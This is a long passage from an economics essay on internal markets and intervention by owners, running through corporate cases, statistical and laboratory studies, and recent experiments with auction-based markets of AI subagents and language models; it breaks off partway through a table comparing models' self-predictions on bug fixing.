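Google bought Slide in August 2010 for $182 million, plus $46 million in bonuses for staff who stayed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Slide’s Levchin takes lead role in Google’s social efforts* (2010). Within weeks Slide's founder, Max Levchin, also had a leading role in Google's own social media projects, so the unit's independence was in some doubt from the start. A year later Google closed Slide and Levchin left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google shuts down Slide, Max Levchin departs* (2011). Many of Slide's 125 employees moved to other Google teams.

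Boulton (2011), in *Google Deadpools Slide Social Software Unit*, cites an unnamed source who linked Slide's closure to Larry Page. Page had replaced Eric Schmidt as chief executive and wanted Google to concentrate on fewer products. If the source was right, Slide had relied on a promise that didn't bind the next chief executive. The models of repeated promises treat the owner as one person with a long future, but companies change leaders, and a new leader may not care about a predecessor's promises.

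However, closing a unit doesn't always mean breaking a promise. Independent start-ups also close when they do badly, and an internal competition works only if the owner is willing to close the losers. Without figures on Slide's performance, we can't tell whether Google closed it too soon or made a sound decision. YouTube, Mayer's other example, became one of the largest media businesses in the world.

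Google kept a much more expensive promise to its self-driving car team. The Truth About Cars' *Google Car Staffers Enriched Themselves by Giving Their Boss the Finger* (2017) describes a 2010 pay scheme that gave some employees equity and bonuses tied to the unit's valuation. In 2015 Google applied a multiplier to the accumulated bonuses. One employee's multiplier was 16, which would turn $500,000 of bonuses into $8 million. Several people received millions of dollars, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the payments had helped raise its research spending.

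This is a rare example of an owner continuing to pay a market-style reward after the reward had become very large. The enterprise in Horvat's story had cancelled a much smaller one. But the payments also made it easy to leave, since rewards of this kind can give employees enough money to start a business, and many of the team's senior people went on to found competing companies.

Such pay also causes resentment, as it may have at Tenneco. The investor Rob Coneybeer told Scientific American, in *Google Will No Longer Build Driverless Cars*, that it is hard to pay one employee millions to build an autonomous car without upsetting colleagues whose duller work earns much of the revenue. He thought Alphabet's structure, in which each venture has its own chief executive, would make such differences in pay easier to sustain.

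The car project later became Waymo, a separate Alphabet subsidiary that now runs driverless taxis. A blog post from the time, *Google car is now Waymo*, welcomed the change because start-ups have more freedom than units of large corporations. Its example was Uber, which skirted the law and sometimes broke it until the law changed. A unit of Google could hardly have done the same, since a scandal would have damaged the whole company. Waymo has lasted, but over time Alphabet gave it more of the features of a separate firm.

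### Haier

Haier, a Chinese household appliance maker, runs the best-known lasting internal market. Since the 2000s it has divided itself into thousands of small businesses, many with about a dozen people, and promised them control over their plans, hiring and pay. The businesses that serve customers contract with the others for design, manufacturing and other services, but may use outside suppliers instead. Head office sets ambitious targets, and the leader of a business that keeps missing them can be replaced. Haier became one of the world's largest appliance makers under this system and introduced a version of it at GE Appliances after buying that company in 2016.

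The right to buy elsewhere probably matters a lot. Williamson worried that an owner could manipulate transfer prices, but an outside supplier's offer gives both sides a price that head office doesn't set. Haier also replaces leaders according to targets announced in advance, which leaves less room for arbitrary intervention than Oticon's committee had.

Haier is the strongest counterexample to the claim that internal markets can't last, but much of its fame comes from admiring management writers. Similar writers had praised Oticon, and Foss found that some still presented its spaghetti organization as a lasting success after the company had abandoned it. Haier also grew during a long boom in China, which would have helped it under almost any structure.

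### Socialist economies that imitated markets

A state that owns nearly every firm is an example of the giant company in Williamson's puzzle. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that such a state could copy the market. A planning board would set prices and tell managers to treat them as given. The managers would produce their goods as cheaply as possible, and expand production until one more unit cost as much to make as its price. The board would raise the price of steel if it ran short and lower it if it piled up. Consumers would choose what to buy, and workers would choose where to work.

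Friedrich Hayek famously objected that the board could never gather the knowledge it needed. Ludwig von Mises also doubted the managers' incentives. In Foss's summary, Mises argued that managers who were only "playing market" would not plan far ahead, because the authorities could always overrule them, and would take less care over their decisions because they wouldn't own the results. Mises made this argument in 1949, decades before Williamson made a similar one about companies.

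Hungary came closer than most socialist countries to trying Lange's plan. After years of discussion, the government introduced a complete set of new economic rules on 1 January 1968. It stopped giving state firms compulsory instructions about what to produce, and profit was supposed to guide them instead. The government did not follow the plan exactly, but it promised firms much more independence.

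The government kept intervening, however. Prices could move only within limits, and the authorities expected firms to keep making some products at a loss. Firms were supposed to receive import licences automatically, but the old controls on trade largely survived. The government also taxed away much of firms' profits. Firms left with too little for wage increases or loan repayments could regularly get a subsidy or a tax reduction.

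Kornai's idea of the soft budget constraint came from this kind of experience. A single rescue need not do much harm if nobody expects another. But Kornai (1986) argued in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that firms that count on being rescued pay less attention to prices and waste more.

A firm that expects to be rescued has less reason to make an effort, much as it does when its owner takes part of every saving. The Hungarian government weakened incentives in both ways by taxing successful firms heavily and rescuing unsuccessful ones.

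Unlike Dewatripont and Maskin's profit-seeking funder, the Hungarian government also had reasons other than profit to rescue firms. Closing a large firm would have put its workers out of a job and left customers without a supplier. The reform still made firms freer and, in many respects, more efficient than they had been under detailed planning, though it seems to have fallen well short of creating a real market. Progress slowed after 1972, so we can't tell from the experiment what a government that kept to its own rules would have achieved.

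### Problems with relying on cases

People tend to write about internal markets when something dramatic has happened. Williamson chose Tenneco to illustrate an argument, and reporters had good reason to visit Sears while it was in trouble. A conglomerate that has left a division alone for thirty years is unlikely to attract much interest.

Uneven coverage of successes and failures can badly distort the picture. Suppose 100 companies set up internal markets, and 80 do well while 20 fail. If writers cover half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, readers will hear of ten failures and four successes. Coverage can also be biased towards successes. Companies like to publicise their new structures and rarely announce that they have dropped them, which may be why Oticon's reputation lasted longer than its spaghetti organization.

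Most of Kimes's sources had left Sears, and many wouldn't give their names. Former employees often know a company's faults, but they may also be more critical than those who stay.

None of these cases includes a similar organisation for comparison, either one without an internal market or one that kept its promises. Measuring the effect of Lampert's plan would require a retailer with the same neglected stores and competitors, but with departments that still shared their profits. The verdict also depends on when each case is judged. Observers in the mid-1990s saw Oticon as a triumph, and Sears shares rose by 12% on the day the company announced its new structure.

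## Statistical and laboratory studies of intervention from above

To know how Tenneco affected Houston Oil, we would need to compare it with a similar company that a conglomerate had tried and failed to buy. Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, assembled a group of such companies to study innovation.

### Inventors after a merger

Seru compared companies whose agreed friendly takeovers went ahead with companies whose agreed friendly takeovers fell through. A buyer might walk away because the target's research looks poor, which would make the comparison unfair. Seru therefore read news reports about each failed deal and kept only the deals that seemed to have collapsed for reasons unrelated to the research, such as the stock market crash of 1987.

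Seru counted each company's patents and measured their novelty by how often later patents cited them. After the merger, the novelty of the acquired companies' research fell by about 60% relative to that of companies that escaped a takeover.

At Houston Oil, the visible damage came from people leaving. But in Seru's sample, inventors left both groups at similar rates, and most of the decline came from those who stayed. The impact of the average inventor's work fell by more than half after a merger.

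Novelty fell when a company joined a conglomerate in a different line of business, but Seru found no such change when the buyer was in a related one. The fall was also larger if the buyer already ran an active internal capital market, in which head office collects cash from its divisions and decides which of them may spend it. Williamson's argument about weakened incentives should apply to almost any merger, but Seru's pattern suggests that the damage depends on how the owner uses its power, or on how inventors expect it to.

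Seru's explanation resembles the models of lobbying. Researchers who could lose their funding have a reason to exaggerate, so head office avoids novel projects, whose prospects are the hardest to check. According to *Firm Boundaries Matter*, conglomerates with more novel research tended to decentralise their research budgets. This fits the explanation, though such firms may differ in other ways.

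The owners may not have lost anything, since Seru found no difference between the two groups in stock market value or accounting profits. The conglomerates that completed their mergers also formed more alliances and joint ventures afterwards, and about 40% of the decline in novelty came from cases in which the buyer did this. Seru interprets the alliances as a remedy by owners who knew their own divisions had become less inventive. If so, these owners moved research outside the firm rather than promising to leave their researchers alone.

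Citations may also undervalue work that is useful mainly to the new owner. Bena, Erel and colleagues, in *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, compared the text of patents by the same inventors before and after a merger, and found that the later patents were 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to the work of the buyer's inventors. Other companies might have less reason to cite such patents, even if the buyer gains a lot from them. According to the theory of hold-up, separate firms are reluctant to make this kind of specialised investment.

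Koh, Wang and You (2020) repeated the comparison with failed mergers and also found that acquired companies became less innovative. But they found that research productivity rose after mergers, and conglomerates produced more innovation than single-business firms while spending less on research. An acquired company can produce fewer inventions and still become more productive if its spending falls faster than its output. Conglomerates did best when their businesses used related technologies or when senior executives coordinated their research, so some intervention seems to have helped.

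American companies that merged in the wave of consolidation around 1900 went on to patent far more than companies in the same technological areas that stayed separate. Seru's result, which is good evidence about diversifying mergers in a later period, therefore shouldn't be extended to all mergers.

### Cancer drugs that nobody stopped

Part of research is deciding when to give up on a project, and a company with many projects may be better at this than an independent firm with only one.

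Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that public companies began testing on patients between 1990 and 2002. Mature companies, most of them with many drugs on sale or in development, sponsored 139 of these. The other 96 came from early-stage companies, which had less than $30 million in revenue and usually only one or two drugs in development.

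Drugs go through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in at most a few dozen patients, Phase II tests whether the drug works, and Phase III tests this again on a much larger scale. The average Phase II trial cost around $23.5 million, so a company that has finished Phase I has good reason to ask whether to continue.

Let p be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X what the drug is then worth, I the cost of the trial and A the value of the drug if the company stops. Shareholders want the trial to go ahead only if

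pX − I ≥ A.

The managers of a one-drug firm may lose their jobs, or the value of their specialised knowledge, if the drug fails. Continuing therefore gives them a private benefit b, and they go ahead if

pX − I + b ≥ A.

Suppose X is $200 million, I is $25 million and A is $5 million. Shareholders want at least a 15% chance of success. If b is $10 million, the managers will accept 10%. They will therefore take a drug with a 12% chance into Phase II, and shareholders will lose $6 million on average compared with stopping. Senior managers at a mature company may enjoy developing drugs just as much, but they have other drugs to choose from and no special reason to protect this one.

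Early-stage firms advanced more of their drugs, and the drugs they advanced did worse. The difference was greatest for early-stage firms with more than $30 million in cash.

| Company | Drugs in Phase I | Reached Phase II within two years | Of these, reached Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 45.3% | 34.9% |
| Early-stage, little cash | 55 | 50.9% | 25.0% |
| Early-stage, ample cash | 41 | 75.6% | 3.2% |

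The last figure means only one drug out of 31 went on to Phase III. Tumours shrank in about 12% of patients in the mature companies' Phase II trials and about 6% in the early-stage firms' trials. Among drugs that had entered Phase II within two years, regulators eventually approved 28.6% of those from mature companies and 8.5% of those from early-stage firms.

Guedj and Scharfstein checked whether the small firms were taking bigger risks for bigger payoffs. The small firms' drugs were not noticeably more novel, and the few that reached the market sold less, averaging $108 million in their third year compared with $204 million for the mature companies' drugs. The sales comparison includes only seven launches from early-stage firms.

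Experience is a more serious alternative explanation. Patricia Danzon, Sean Nicholson and Nuno Sousa Pereira found that experienced companies do much better in large, late-stage trials, which could explain why mature companies' drugs succeeded more often. It is harder to explain this way why small firms with ample cash did worse than small firms with little. But companies tend to raise cash when investors are excited about biotechnology, and investors may then fund weaker drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, adds that companies choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, so success rates are an imperfect guide to how well a company makes decisions.

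The figures for small firms fit Dewatripont and Maskin's argument that spare cash keeps bad projects alive. A firm that has run out of money has to persuade an outsider to pay for the next trial. But mature companies had far more cash and still stopped more of their drugs. It seems to have helped that they had something better to spend the money on, an advantage that a separate firm with one project can't copy.

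Guedj and Scharfstein ask why, in that case, scientists start small firms instead of selling their ideas to a large one. They suggest that a scientist who sells loses control over later discoveries, and that no contract could promise proper rewards for all of them. Ownership then gives scientists a strong incentive to make discoveries, but an equally strong one to keep testing a drug that doesn't work. This fits Seru's result, since a large owner may discourage new ideas and still be better at dropping bad ones.

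### Moving money between divisions

The same trade-off affects investment in general. Suppose a conglomerate has two divisions that each earn $50 million. The strong one earns a 20% return on what it invests and the weak one earns 5%. If each invests its own earnings, the total return is $12.5 million. If head office gives everything to the strong division, and that division can still earn 20% on the full amount, the total rises to $20 million. But if head office takes $20 million from the strong division to help the weak one, the total falls to $9.5 million.

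Economists have proposed theories for both possibilities. Jeremy Stein argued in 1997 that head office can pick winners better than outside investors can. But in 2000 Stein and David Scharfstein published a model in which the managers of weak divisions lobby hardest, because their divisions lose less output when they spend time on it, and the chief executive placates them with extra investment. Critics call this pattern "corporate socialism".

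Several studies from around that time reported that diversified companies did move money towards divisions in industries with poor prospects. Others, including one by Vojislav Maksimovic and Gordon Phillips, found that companies moved it towards more productive uses. Researchers could not observe a division's prospects directly, so they often judged them by the stock market value of independent firms in the same industry. But a conglomerate's paper mill might have better or worse prospects than the average independent paper company, so a sensible investment could look like a subsidy.

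Judith Chevalier tested this in 2004 by looking at companies that later merged with a firm in another industry. Some of the investment patterns that other economists had attributed to subsidies were already present before the merger, when neither company could have been subsidising the other, so common ownership is unlikely to have caused them.

A similar problem affects studies of company value. In the mid-1990s economists found that investors valued conglomerates at less than a matching set of independent firms, which seemed to show that diversification was harmful. But suppose an industry has strong firms worth $100 million and weak ones worth $80 million, and only the weak ones diversify. Even if diversifying doesn't change their value, they will be worth $20 million less than the strong firms that didn't diversify. Later studies argued that this kind of selection, together with poor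 data, could explain the discount. The discount also varied over time, since investors didn't mark down the big acquisitive conglomerates of the 1960s until the early 1970s.

Comparing large and small firms is therefore not enough to support Hanson's belief that the largest firms would do better if they split up. Seru tried to avoid this problem by using failed mergers, and found no loss in value.

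A head office's power to move money between divisions may be most valuable when outside investors are in trouble. Matvos and Seru, in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, found that American conglomerates shifted resources between industries when shocks hit the financial sector. Independent firms can't do this for one another. An owner who had promised never to touch a division's earnings would have to break that promise to move the money when it was most useful.

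### People who would not give up control

New owners seldom leave an acquired business as it was. Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala found in *Postmerger Restructuring and the Boundaries of the Firm* that within three years, buyers sold 27% of the plants they had acquired and closed another 19%. Many of these decisions may have been good. To show that owners interfere too much, a researcher has to know what they would have gained by staying out, which is easier to establish in a laboratory.

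Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, ran such an experiment with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. The game was a version of Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, and each pair of players had to choose one of 36 cards:

1. One player, the principal, starts with the right to choose the card and can either keep this right or hand it to the other player, the agent. Handing it over is irreversible.
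2. Both players decide how much effort to put into finding out what the cards are worth. More effort gives a better chance of learning this but costs more.
3. The player without the right to choose recommends a card, and the other player chooses one.

One card is best for the principal and another is best for the agent. A third pays both players a safe 10 points, and the remaining 33 pay nothing. In the version where delegation is most attractive, the principal earns 40 points from their own best card and 35 from the agent's. The agent earns 40 points from their own best card and 20 from the principal's.

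A principal who gives up control here loses at most 5 points on the card. In return, the agent searches harder, because they can now choose the card that is best for them. In theory, delegation raises the agent's chance of learning what the cards are worth from 35% to 55% and the principal's expected earnings from 23.3 to 25.6 points, so a principal who cared only about money would always delegate.

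Principals delegated only 42.7% of the time, and 40% of them never delegated in ten rounds. Those who kept control averaged 18.4 points a round, while those who gave it up averaged 26.6. In another version, where the agent also had little to lose from the principal's choice, principals delegated 35.5% of the time and again earned less when they didn't. The players responded to incentives to some extent. When the agent's favourite card was worth only 20 to the principal, which made keeping control the better choice, delegation fell to around 15%.

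An expectation that the agents would be lazy explains few of the principals' decisions to keep control. Fehr and colleagues asked the principals what they expected, and in 92% of the cases where principals kept control in the first version, their own forecasts implied that they would have earned more by delegating and then choosing their effort sensibly. Practice didn't eliminate the reluctance to delegate either. In a 50-round game with larger gains from delegation, principals delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

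The principals seem to have disliked being overruled. Some delegated, learned which card was best, and then saw the agent choose a different one. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than if they had earned the same amount without knowing about the better card. Fehr and colleagues also tried a version in which principals who delegated couldn't search, and so could never be overruled. Delegation rose to 67.1%, compared with 41.3% in a similar game where overruling was possible, even though delegation paid less. Fehr and colleagues think the principals were avoiding regret.

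Unlike Williamson's owner, these principals could bind themselves completely and at no cost, but most of the time they chose not to. The experiment supports Hanson's suspicion that owners won't stay out even when they can. It goes a little further, because the students declined to bind themselves even without the salaries and status that Hanson's executives had to protect.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a way to measure how much people value control for its own sake, and found that a large majority of their subjects did. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment with very similar results, and found that teams valued control about as much as individuals did. This makes it less likely that a board or committee would avoid the problem just because several people share the decision.

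The card experiment also showed that agents often made no effort when the principal kept control. In the version where delegation was most profitable, this happened in about half of their choices for such rounds. Giving up just 0.06 points would have bought them a 5% chance of learning what the cards were worth, and principals who learned nothing themselves nearly always followed the agent's recommendation. Some people apparently stop trying when someone else has the final say, even when they would gain by trying. An owner would lose these people's effort even if it used its authority well.

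These were small decisions by strangers who met for one round at a time, and the average player took home about $35. A chief executive has more to lose by keeping too much control, and can get to know a division manager over several years. Some of the principals also delegated regularly, so a company might be able to find owners or managers who don't mind giving up control. The explanation depends on human feelings, so an owner who didn't fear regret might behave differently.

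### When frequent intervention went with better results

The research so far treats intervention mostly as a risk to incentives. Foss had taken a similar view for years, but departed from it in a study with Phillip Nell, Torben Pedersen and Michael Glock, *Functional Strategy Implementation in Multi-Unit Organizations* (2025). They surveyed 528 subunits of a large European financial services company across 13 countries. The subunits belonged to 48 functions, such as IT and personnel, and had to carry out the strategy that headquarters set for their function.

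Foss and colleagues asked how often people throughout a function thought that headquarters overruled its subunits, whereas earlier studies had usually looked at one subunit's relationship with headquarters. They collected answers at two points in time and from more than one person, and adjusted for structural and demographic differences. Subunits carried out their strategy better in functions where people thought headquarters intervened often.

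Foss argues that people judge an intervention partly by how headquarters treats everyone else. If headquarters almost never steps in, a manager it overrules may take this as a sign of distrust. If it steps in often, an intervention is normal and shows people which plans headquarters cares about. Selective intervention might then be worse than frequent intervention because it is rare and hard to predict. But Oticon's staff resented interventions even though the reviews came at regular intervals, so predictable timing may not be enough to prevent resentment.

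Foss and colleagues measured how often headquarters intervened in each function, so the main comparison is between 48 functions in one company, a smaller sample than the number of subunits. The study also relies on employees' perceptions. A function with a clear strategy and an energetic head might carry out its plans well and also make headquarters' involvement more visible, even if that involvement did little.

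More importantly, the study measures how well units carry out a strategy that headquarters has already chosen, and it is not surprising that more attention from headquarters helps with that. Seru, by contrast, measured whether inventors came up with ideas that nobody had planned. A bank may well want its IT departments in 13 countries to follow the same plan, and lose little if their managers stop experimenting. The result is less informative about an owner that runs units in competition because it doesn't yet know which plan is best.

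## Experiments with markets inside AI systems

Computer scientists have built internal markets out of software since the 1980s, mostly to find better ways of solving problems, but the results also bear on Williamson's puzzle. Researchers can run a software market many times and change one rule at a time, whereas nobody could run Sears both with and without its internal market. The traders are also programs, with no rank to protect or colleagues to envy.

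### How an auction can run an AI system

The traders in these markets are subagents, parts of a larger AI system that each choose their own actions. A subagent might be a short program that moves a block or a language model that checks a calculation. At each step of a task, the subagents bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the subagent that acted before it, and collects any reward from the task.

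Suppose three subagents solve a problem in turn with winning bids of 10, 30 and 60, and the solution earns a reward of 100. The first subagent pays its 10 to the system because no other subagent acted before it.

| Subagent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 30 from the second | 20 |
| Second | 30 | 60 from the third | 30 |
| Third | 60 | 100 as the reward | 40 |

Only the third subagent collects the reward, but the other two also profit because each left the problem in a state that the next one would pay more for. If the second subagent had left the problem in such a bad state that nobody would bid more than 5 to take over, it would have lost 25. A subagent that keeps doing this runs out of money, without anyone at the centre having to work out which step went wrong.

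Each payment is a kind of transfer price. Williamson's division manager had to worry that head office would lower the transfer price, but here the next bidder's offer sets the price.

### The Hayek machine

The computer scientist John Holland proposed this payment rule in the 1980s and called it the bucket brigade. His own systems rarely linked more than a few steps together. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) attributes this to poorly defined property rights. Many of Holland's subagents were active at once and shared the reward, so a subagent could profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if it had made things worse.

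Baum and Durdanovic named their own system Hayek and built it on three principles:

1. Some subagent owns everything at all times, because the winner of each auction buys the whole problem.
2. Trade is voluntary. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.
3. Trade conserves money, so whatever one subagent pays, another receives.

If subagents accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can then make money only by helping the system earn more from the outside world.

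The first subagents were random code. Rich ones created mutated copies of themselves, gave each copy some starting money and took about a tenth of its profits. The system deleted any subagent whose wealth fell below its starting capital. It also charged a tiny tax on computing time, which disadvantaged wasteful programs.

The main test was a puzzle in which the system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. The system earned a reward only if it finished the stack and declared itself done. When Baum and Durdanovic supplied a function that counted the correct blocks, their best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, using hundreds of subagents acting in sequence. The other learning methods they tried got no further than eight blocks, even with the same function.

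The subagents had also divided up the work without anyone planning it. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks, about a thousand "stackers" competed to add right ones, and "closers" declared the puzzle finished. The machine was less successful on other puzzles. It learned to solve about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube and, over several runs, 15 of the 40 puzzles in the game Rush Hour.

Baum and Durdanovic then tested what happened when they broke their own rules. In one version, a higher bid improved a subagent's chance of winning the auction but didn't guarantee it, and the system never solved a puzzle with more than six blocks. When new subagents received money from outside the system, or a bug let subagents create money, they survived on this money and stopped cooperating. Setting the tax too high also made the economy collapse.

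Economists would recognise some of these failures. Giving subagents free money works like a soft budget constraint, since they no longer need customers to survive. Letting a lower bidder win at random is a little like an owner overruling the auction, though a sensible owner would have a reason. The subagents also couldn't predict when it would happen. The version with random winners presumably failed because bad programs survived by luck, whereas Williamson's manager stops making an effort because he or she expects to lose the reward.

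### A proof that self-interest can produce the best plan

The Hayek machine worked, but nobody had proved that it should. Subagents that each pursue their own profit might settle into a pattern that is bad for the whole system. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) found a version of the market in which the best overall plan is also a stable outcome of the subagents' self-interest.

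They used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A subagent's bid then determines whether it wins but not how much it pays, so it does best to bid what the right to act is worth to it. Suppose acting is worth 60 and the highest rival bid is 50. Any bid above 50 wins at a price of 50, for a profit of 10, while a bid below 50 loses the auction and that profit. Bidding more than 60 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 60 and the subagent's bid, and then the subagent wins at a loss.

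This rule causes trouble when there are several steps. If the previous subagent receives the highest bid but the winner pays only the second-highest, no one pays the difference. A winner without a close rival could also bid 1,000 instead of 60 without paying more, which would make the step before it look far more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Their remedy is to give every subagent an exact clone. Clones value each step equally, so when both bid that value, the top two bids are the same and the winner pays what the previous subagent receives.

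Chang and colleagues proved that with clones, truthful bidding is an equilibrium. If every subagent bids the true long-run value of its action, none can gain by changing only its own bid. The highest bidder at each step is then always the subagent that should act, so together the subagents carry out the best possible plan.

However, the auction can have other equilibria, including ones where a worse subagent keeps acting. Suppose one subagent would create a value of 1 by acting and another would create 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to take its place, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Cloning the first subagent makes this less likely, because if the clone also bids 100, the winner pays 100 for something worth 1 and soon learns to bid less.

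The theorem doesn't guarantee that subagents will learn the right bids, but small experiments were encouraging. In one, the system had to move along a row of positions to reach a reward at the far end, and the versions without clones failed to find the best policy. In another, a market chose among three pretrained skills. When the rewarded goal changed, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills.

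AI systems are usually trained by letting one central objective adjust every part, which Chang and colleagues compare to a command economy. Their theorem shows that an internal market can match the best central plan, so common ownership doesn't by itself prevent self-interested parts from working well together. But the proof assumes a fixed payment rule, which a division manager in a firm can't count on.

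### A market of language models

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Baum's economy with language models in place of small pieces of code. All the subagents in a market ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions, which told them when to bid and what to do if they won. The researchers deliberately kept each subagent weak. In a mathematics test, planners, executors and verifiers could write only short passages, and in a finance test each subagent could use only one of four research tools.

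The winner of each auction pays its bid to the previous winner, as in the earlier example. Between tasks, subagents pay rent, and the system deletes those whose wealth has fallen below zero. It then adds new subagents. Some are copies of rich subagents with small changes to their instructions, and others are bankrupt subagents with new instructions meant to correct what went wrong.

Each subagent keeps the same bid for life. The system sets a newcomer's bid slightly above the highest rival bid in its first auction, so every newcomer gets at least one trial. Suppose the best rival bids 30 and the newcomer bids 31. If the next subagent pays only 25 to take over, the newcomer loses 6 each time and eventually goes bankrupt. If the next subagent pays 40, the newcomer earns 9 each time and the system may copy it. The copy bids slightly more than 31 and takes over the work. Over time, bids rise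 towards the value of the work, though no subagent calculates that value. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language models choose their own bids, but the fixed rule worked best.

They tested these markets on five kinds of task.

| Task | Market | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), % correct | 43.9 on average, 57.0 in the best run | 51.9 for one unrestricted agent |
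| Financial research, % correct | 60.0 after training | 45.0 for one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research, % correct | 8.5 on average, 20.0 at best | 1.8 on average, 5.0 at best, for agents that improve by sharing experience |
| Chip design, energy use multiplied by delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
| Moving data between cloud services, cost | 673 on average, 657 at best | 930 for a program that evolves its own code |

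The mathematics result got the most attention. In the best run, the market's score rose from 15.9% before training to 57.0% afterwards, which beat a single agent that used the same model and could work through the whole problem. The average score after training was 43.9%, so a typical market did worse than the single agent. That average was still a large improvement for subagents that could each write only a few lines.

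The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each, so one right answer was worth five percentage points. The best score in science was four right answers, compared with one for the rival method. The chip design result is more convincing because it covers 24 design problems, and the markets repeatedly arrived at an efficient arrangement that engineers already knew but nobody had built into the system.

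To find out which parts of the market mattered, Qi and colleagues removed them one at a time in the finance test.

| Version | Average % correct |
|---|---|
| Complete market | 52.5 |
| No auction | 48.0 |
| No copying of rich subagents | 33.5 |
| No corrected versions of bankrupt subagents | 26.0 |

Removing the auction lowered the market's score by less than one question out of 20. Removing either way of adding new subagents lowered it far more, to below the 45.0% scored by a single unrestricted agent. These figures are rough, but they suggest that copying successes and correcting failures produced most of the market's gains. Dewatripont and Maskin's funder couldn't keep a promise to close failing units, but here the program deleted bankrupt subagents automatically.

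An internal market might also turn back into a single agent if one subagent became too powerful. Qi and colleagues tested this by adding a generalist that could use all four finance tools. The system briefly copied it, but then only one generalist remained while the specialists multiplied. A cartel would be harder to stop because payments between its members cancel out, so it can survive as long as the group as a whole doesn't lose money. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it could even become a monopoly.

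These markets were small, with 10 to 17 subagents, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute. The team has not yet compared a market with a single model given the same amount of computing, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the market and how much from doing more work on each problem.

### Too much competition and too little

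The clones in Chang's theorem create a new difficulty. If acting is worth 60 to each of two clones, both bid 60, and the winner pays 60 and makes no profit. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that no business would enter such a market, because it would take on risk for no profit. Nor would anyone copy their own agent just to compete with it.

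This objection is serious in the open market that Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research have in mind, where different companies own the agents. It matters less within one system, whose owner can copy any subagent and doesn't need its consent to trade.

Too little competition is worse. Suppose only one subagent can do the last step in the earlier chain. It has no reason to bid 60 when a bid of 1 would win. The second subagent, which paid 30, receives 1 and loses 29. Once it goes bankrupt, nobody buys from the first subagent, and the problem stays unsolved even though solving it would pay 100. This is the same hold-up problem as in the printing press example, because the second subagent has already paid for work that only one buyer can use.

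Gemp and colleagues demonstrated the collapse with simulated translators, each translating between one pair of languages at a small cost. A finished translation earned $1, and the cheapest route from French to Korean, through Spanish and English, cost $0.04. With one translator for each pair, each was the only buyer and bid almost nothing, so the chain collapsed. With two translators for each pair, whose costs differed slightly, two of the four methods for learning to bid kept the market working. All four methods did so with four translators for each pair.

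A second-price auction doesn't solve the problem of a sole bidder. That bidder may honestly bid $0.88, but it pays nothing because there is no second bid, so the seller also gets nothing unless the operator pays it the $0.88. Gemp and colleagues therefore preferred the ordinary rule, in which the winner pays its own bid. Subagents then learn to bid somewhat less than an action is worth, and competition limits how much less.

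They then tested markets of small language models. In the "News Market", subagents searched separate collections of documents about invented corporate scandals until another subagent bid to write the answer. Another test used HotpotQA, an existing set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs.

| System | News Market, correct | Cost per question | HotpotQA, correct | Cost per question |
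|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small model | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Market of small models | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
| One larger model | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |

In the News Market, the small models scored close to the larger one at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, the market did no better than one small model and cost eight times as much. The results also depended on how the subagents learned to bid. Another standard learning method cut the News Market score to 40.0%, below that of one small model.

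The market was more useful for deciding how long to work on hard mathematics problems. One subagent bid to submit the current answer, and the system revised the answer only when another subagent bid more. The market solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 revisions each. A central manager that decided when to revise solved 72.6% with an average of 0.24 revisions, and a single attempt with no revision solved 69.2%.

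These markets still relied on a central language model, which rated how useful every subagent would be before each auction. The subagents based their bids on these ratings. In the News Market, the designers instructed this assessor to give the answer writer 0 or 1 out of 10 while facts were missing and to give the right document searchers at least 8. The assessor therefore did much of the planning that the market was supposed to replace. It also accounted for most of the cost on HotpotQA, where the subagents cost only 0.019¢ per question.

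### Bidders that misjudge themselves

A market helps its owner most when the bidders have information the owner lacks. Suppose a cheap model and an expensive one can each accurately predict whether it can fix a particular software bug. Even if the owner knows nothing about the bug, an auction will assign it to the cheap model when that model can fix it, to the expensive one when only that one can, and to neither when both would fail, which avoids wasting money.

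In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested whether language models have this knowledge. They showed six models 93 real software bugs and asked each model to estimate its chance of fixing each bug and how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) the attempt would use. Three of the models fixed exactly the same share of the bugs but had very different expectations.

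| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
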